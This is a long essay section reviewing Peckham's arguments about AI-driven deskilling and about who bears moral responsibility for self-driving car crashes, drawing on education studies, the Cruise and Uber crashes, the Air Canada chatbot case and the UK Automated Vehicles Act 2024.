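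The remark about dignity covers two losses. People who lose their jobs to AI lose the purpose that work gave them, whatever happens to their skills. People who keep their jobs but let AI do the interesting parts may still have a salary and a title, but less of what Peckham values in work. According to Wu, the book's ninth chapter mostly addresses job loss, briefly considering a universal basic income and calling for a fresh look at the theology of work. A basic income would not solve the problem of people handing the interesting parts of their jobs to AI.

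In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. Participants also described putting less effort into producing material and more into checking it, fitting it into their work and supervising the AI.

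This fits Peckham's warning, but it does not show that anyone lost a skill. The workers described their own thinking, and the researchers never tested what they could do without AI. Some workers may have put less effort into tasks that didn't deserve much. Despite its weaknesses, the drop in unaided detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres is more direct evidence of lost skill than anything in this survey.

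### Learners who never gain the skill

Peckham's case is strongest on children and students, who have to learn a skill before they can decide whether to give it up. In his June 2026 article, he cites a London School of Economics survey in which 97% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI tools and 58% said the tools made their lives better. He also quotes a Brookings Institution report that describes AI as a "cognitive surrogate" that diminishes children's development when they use it liberally. One student told Brookings, "it's easy, you don't have to use your brain". These are good reasons to worry, but finding out whether children learn less would require testing them without AI.

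For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Connectivity between brain regions was strongest in people without tools, weaker in those using search and weakest in those using ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

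The finding on search engines somewhat supports the book's advice to use a search engine instead of an assistant. But many search engines now put an AI answer at the top of the page, so the choice is less clear than it was in 2021. Weaker connectivity during a task may only mean that the task was easier. Only 18 people returned for the fourth session, in which the researchers swapped the conditions, so the study provides little evidence about lasting harm.

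In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version of it, or with only their books and notes. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with hints and information about common mistakes, and it did not give full answers. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher.

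Then all of them took an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had it, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as pupils without AI. Many in the chatbot group had just asked for the answers. This is the best evidence for Peckham in any of these studies. The pupils did not realise that they had learned less, so telling them to use AI "thoughtfully" may not be enough.

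### Should AI write code or check it?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report an experiment at Anthropic that bears on Peckham's advice about programming. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library new to them. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without one. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. It finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

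The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves, which was probably how they learned. That supports Peckham's view that people should write code, but it counts against having AI check their code, at least for learners, because they learn much of the skill by finding their own mistakes.

The researchers also looked at how people used the assistant. Four participants relied on it mainly to debug or verify their code, roughly as Peckham recommends, and were among those who averaged below 40%. Two others, who let it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, were among those who averaged 65% or more. These groups are far too small to be conclusive, and better learners may have chosen better ways to use the tool. Still, the results suggest that Peckham makes the wrong distinction, and that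 who types the code may matter less than whether the person finds out why it works.

### How much depends on design?

A well-designed AI tutor can help students learn more. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, studied 194 students in a Harvard physics course. In one week, half the students had a lesson in class, with group exercises and help from instructors, while the other half studied the same material at home with an AI tutor. The following week they swapped. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, typically in less time.

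The instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to take students through them one step at a time. Without that, it might well have just given students the answer, as the ordinary chatbot did with the Turkish pupils. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much students remembered months later. Harvard students may also be unusually willing to do the work. But the result rules out any general claim that learning from AI makes people passive.

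The evidence on how assistants are designed is better than the evidence on how people use them, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, while Shen and Tamkin's engineers chose their own approach. The design evidence also fits Peckham's argument that designers build their values into products. A company that wants satisfied users has a reason to offer the version that gives the answer, and a school has a reason to pay for the one that doesn't. Peckham underestimates how much good a version that doesn't give the answer can do.

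### Giving up old skills for new ones

A common reply is that people have always dropped old skills when something better came along. Peckham's book gives the example of the abbot Johannes Trithemius, who in 1492 urged monks to go on copying books by hand, partly because copying took more diligence than printing. It did take more diligence, but printing eventually let ordinary people read the Bible in their own language, which Peckham calls a good outcome, and hardly anyone now regrets the loss of the scribes' skill.

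The reply is convincing when using the new tool doesn't require the old skill. People who read printed books don't need to copy manuscripts, but people who use AI to write code need to notice when the code is wrong, and Shen and Tamkin found the biggest gap in debugging. As the systems make fewer mistakes, that need will shrink, and the reply will become more convincing for many jobs. It is much less convincing for an 11-year-old learning to write, because children also learn to organise their thoughts by writing.

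### Assistants that act for their users

Most of this research concerns chatbots that answer questions, but newer products can also act for the user. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Peckham anticipated something like this. In his book, he discusses Google Duplex, a project to let an assistant reserve restaurant tables and make appointments by itself, and asks who really benefits from such convenience.

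Few people will miss the skill of booking a table, but they may also give up the choice of restaurant, or of what to say to a friend when an agent answers the email. The term "proxy agency" fits this better than it fits help with an essay, because the agent's choice takes effect in the world, sometimes before the user has seen it. The company that runs the agent could also profit from influencing those choices, as a feed's owner profits from choosing posts. Users can keep control by approving each purchase and message, but they may still defer to the agent, as the radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions they were free to overrule.

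## Self-driving vehicles and moral responsibility

A user can cancel a table if an AI agent books the wrong restaurant, but a passenger in a self-driving taxi can't approve each turn in advance, and a bad decision may kill someone who never agreed to the journey. According to Wu's review in *Book Reviews*, Peckham devotes the eighth chapter of his book to whether a machine such as a self-driving car should bear moral responsibility for its actions, and he concludes that responsibility must stay with a human.

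Peckham treats free will as the foundation of moral responsibility. Adam and Eve had to answer for eating the fruit because they could have chosen not to. A self-driving car cannot choose in this way, so blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a tree that falls on someone. An evangelical statement on AI took the same position in 2019, describing technology as "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2019).

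This argument rules out the machine as the responsible party, but it doesn't show that a human is responsible for every crash. If free choice makes people responsible, there may be crashes in which nobody chose badly.

### What a passenger hands over

Peckham seems to contradict himself about self-driving taxis. In November 2023 he wrote that when we step into one, "we're handing over moral agency to that vehicle". Four months later he wrote that people cannot delegate moral agency to an artefact at all, which would mean that passengers cannot hand it over to a taxi.

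The two sentences are consistent if passengers hand over control but the car takes on no responsibility. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler describes self-driving cars in roughly this way, as systems to which people cede a significant degree of control. The cars don't need goals of their own for people to do this. Xu, at the University of Edinburgh, quotes a standard definition under which young children and animals can be agents without being moral agents, while cars are not agents at all. Peckham begins his taxi sentence with "Effectively", so he may have meant only that people treat the car as if it could make moral choices.

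That removes the contradiction but leaves open who is responsible. Writing about ChatGPT in 2024, Peckham said that "we are responsible for the output". This is reasonable for an email, which people can read before they send it, but passengers can't review a lane change before the car makes it. Passengers have never had to answer for an ordinary taxi driver's mistakes either. They give up control there too, but to a driver who takes responsibility for the driving. Nobody in a driverless taxi takes that responsibility, so Peckham's "we" has to mean people outside the car.

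Peckham's remarks about taxis would benefit from the precision he seeks in *An AI Harms and Governance Framework for Trustworthy AI* (2024), an article for the IEEE engineering magazine *Computer*. There he notes a common concern that guidelines for trustworthy AI lack precise definitions, which can make them hard to apply. He proposes a framework of harms and governance to make the assessment and deployment of AI more precise. The abstract is entirely secular and sets trustworthiness as the goal.

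### Who answers for a crash?

Early on 26 July 2026, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into the front of a Waymo robotaxi that was driving itself with two riders inside. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises Waymo's crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and both riders said they were hurt. Local television reported that the cause was under investigation.

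The riders chose the destination but are not responsible for how the car drove. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2015) argued that users of such cars together impose a small risk on everyone else, so they share responsibility for that risk and should cover its cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. In this modest sense, Peckham's "we" can be responsible without any one passenger being to blame.

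Waymo runs the service and develops the software, so it is responsible for whether the car braked or swerved as well as it could have, for maintaining its fleet, and for reporting the crash truthfully. The firm that built the vehicle is responsible for the brakes and airbags. Regulators are responsible for allowing the cars on the road and for acting on the crash reports.

Waymo is still not to blame when another car crosses into its lane. The month after the Los Angeles crash, a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was giving way to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

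A San Francisco crash in October 2023 began much like the one in Los Angeles. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

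The false report is easy to judge, because people at Cruise could have told the truth. It is much harder to say who is to blame for the dragging. Someone decided that a car should pull over after a minor collision, which is usually sensible, but no engineer decided to drag a woman along a street.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so its makers can't fully predict its behavior and its operators can't fully control it. It may therefore cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

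Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. Programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, an officer can't control which targets it chooses, and nobody can punish a machine in a way that means anything to it. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

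Critics think the responsibility gap is much smaller than this. Sven Nyholm (2018) compared people and automated cars to a team with the humans in charge. He argued that the humans are the ones to hold responsible because they set the goals, watch how the cars perform and can change or withdraw them. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding people responsible includes practices such as asking them to explain themselves and put things right, which can continue even when nobody deserves to be punished.

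Nyholm's reply works well in the Cruise case, because the company could have foreseen that a car might hit someone and lose track of them, even if it couldn't have foreseen that particular collision. The reply is less convincing for an error that no reasonable amount of testing would have found.

Religion News Service compares the gap with a question that Thomas Aquinas and other medieval theologians asked about how people can be responsible for what they do if an all-knowing God made them. A traditional answer is that God gave people free will. Cars have none, so Peckham's theology suggests that responsibility lies with the people who made them. But the same premise implies that a crash may be nobody's fault if those people took every reasonable precaution. Peckham can still insist on a duty to compensate the victims and prevent the next crash, and somebody can accept that duty before anything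 goes wrong.

The Prindle Institute suggests that people can overemphasize fault in these cases. Someone with a broken leg needs the hospital bill paid whether or not anyone behaved badly.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Peckham's best legal example is about a chatbot rather than a car. He says a judge ruled for a passenger who sued "Canadian Airlines" after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement travel. The airline was Air Canada, as TechTarget's *Trustworthy AI explained with 12 principles and a framework* also says. Christopher Rivers, a tribunal member rather than a judge, decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims mostly online.

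Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, so it refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

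Peckham is right that the company was responsible for its chatbot, and Air Canada's defence is a clear example of the mistake he warns against. But his summary goes a little too far in saying that the company was liable for the accuracy of its website. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, so a company that had taken such care might not be liable for an honest mistake. A small-claims decision like this one also doesn't bind other courts.

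Peckham tells the story just after writing that "we" are responsible for what these systems produce, but Moffatt, who used the chatbot, won the case against the airline. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and the duty fell on the airline because it had put the chatbot there.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

British law will take the same approach to cars. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally" in given places and circumstances. The safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", as quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because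 the average includes people who drive drunk or while texting.

Each authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that a car able to travel with nobody in charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. A passenger in such a car has no duty to drive.

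In other cars there will be a "user-in-charge", someone who isn't controlling the car but is in a position to do so. UK Parliament has legislated that this person commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. But the car can prompt the user to take over, and a user who hasn't done so by the end of the time allowed becomes responsible for the driving again.

People hurt in crashes involving automated vehicles can be compensated before anyone settles who was to blame. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* notes that an earlier law, from 2018, already gave insurers the role of compensating them. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

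Companies that break the rules face fines and can lose their authorisation. They may also commit a crime if they give false safety information and someone dies or is seriously injured, according to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*. The law is meant to deter reports like Cruise's.

The UK government plans to implement the Act in full from the second half of 2027. A permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May 2026, but by early September no operator in London had completed even its first stage, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under the older minicab rules. Those rules require a licensed driver, who stays legally responsible for the whole journey even while the software drives. The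 cars still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers* (2026).

The Act gives Peckham only part of what he asks for. It does not treat the car as responsible, but it mostly holds companies responsible instead, and a company has no more free will than a car does. Peckham would have to look past the company to the people who approved the software or ignored a warning. The law doesn't always require anyone to identify those people. That is better for compensating victims, but identifying a responsible person matters much more for deterring managers from hiding faults.

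### If the cars are safer

The strongest objection to Peckham is that keeping humans at the wheel, as he wants, is also a moral choice, and more people will be hurt by it if automated cars are safer. Around 1,600 people die on British roads each year, nearly all of them in crashes involving human drivers.

The evidence that self-driving cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers is fairly strong for one company, Waymo. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They calculated human crash rates from police and mileage records for the same areas and adjusted them for where in each city the Waymos drove. The Waymos had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has since published figures for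 more than 100 million miles that show a similar gap.

Both sides of the comparison count a vehicle's involvement in a crash regardless of who caused it, so a crash like the one on Venice Boulevard would count against Waymo. But Kusano and most of the other researchers worked for the company. Serious crashes were so rare that the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from about 40% to 99%. The results cover ordinary streets in four American cities, but not motorways, driving in snow or other companies' cars.

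Deaths take much longer to measure. At a rate of *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is *e*^(−*rn*). In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Kusano's study covered about a fifth of that distance.

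In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee says its members remain unconvinced that results from American cities will carry over to London's complex roads. They also heard about cars hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres. These concerns are a good reason to test the cars in London before allowing them into general use there, but they are weak evidence that the cars will drive worse than people.

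How serious the objection is for Peckham depends on what he is asking for. If he only wants humans to answer for the cars, he can welcome the reduction in injuries. If he thinks passengers do wrong by giving up control, he has to explain why their moral agency matters more than preventing injuries to pedestrians. He already accepts using robots to clear mines, where human survival matters more than human involvement. Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* shares Peckham's worry that replacing human decisions erodes moral agency, but grants that machines never get tired or distracted. The worry is real, but only a very large loss of agency would outweigh a reduction in serious crashes anything like Waymo's.

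Peckham's publisher advertises his book by asking whether we should care that a self-driving car might run over a child to save its passenger. We should, but a human driver is no better placed to make that choice. The driver has perhaps a second and acts on reflex, whereas a company can decide months beforehand how its cars should treat people outside them, and regulators can ask it to defend the decision.

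### Accountable only on paper

Part of Peckham's worry still applies even if self-driving cars are safer, because people who stop making moral decisions may get worse at making them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this "moral deskilling" in a 2015 paper. She argued that people acquire moral skills through practice, like other skills, and that new technologies can take away opportunities to practice.

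In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Brian Patrick Green compares moral decision-making to flying a plane. Airlines use autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight and leave take-off and landing to the pilots, who must not lose those skills. In the same way, most people avoid stealing without thinking about it, but they need practice at judging a difficult case or resisting pressure to do wrong. Green also warns that if people hand over too many complex decisions to machines, few will be able to tell when the machines are making mistakes.

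Green argues by analogy and gives no measurements of anyone's moral skill. Applying the argument to passengers seems a stretch, because millions of people have long taken the bus without seeming less considerate than drivers.

It applies much better to the person who is supposed to take over. Pilots keep the hard parts of the job, but a car tends to hand back control when its software can't handle a situation. Its user then has to do the hard part after hours or years without practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants in 1983.

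In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised Vasquez's inattention, Uber's weak safety culture, and the company's failure to guard against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

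Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, so blaming her wasn't simply scapegoating. But Uber had given a bored person the job of catching rare errors, which people do badly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they have little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The Dutch officials who reviewed risk scores without seeing the reasons for them were also formally in charge but had little real control.

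London's new taxis have a responsible human in every car, so they meet Peckham's demand more literally than the Automated Vehicles Act will. They may also fail as the arrangement in Tempe did, if their drivers become less attentive as the software improves. The Act's approach looks better because it holds the company that can change the software responsible for how the car drives. Engineers who study each crash and decide what the car should have done also regularly practise the judgements its passengers no longer make.
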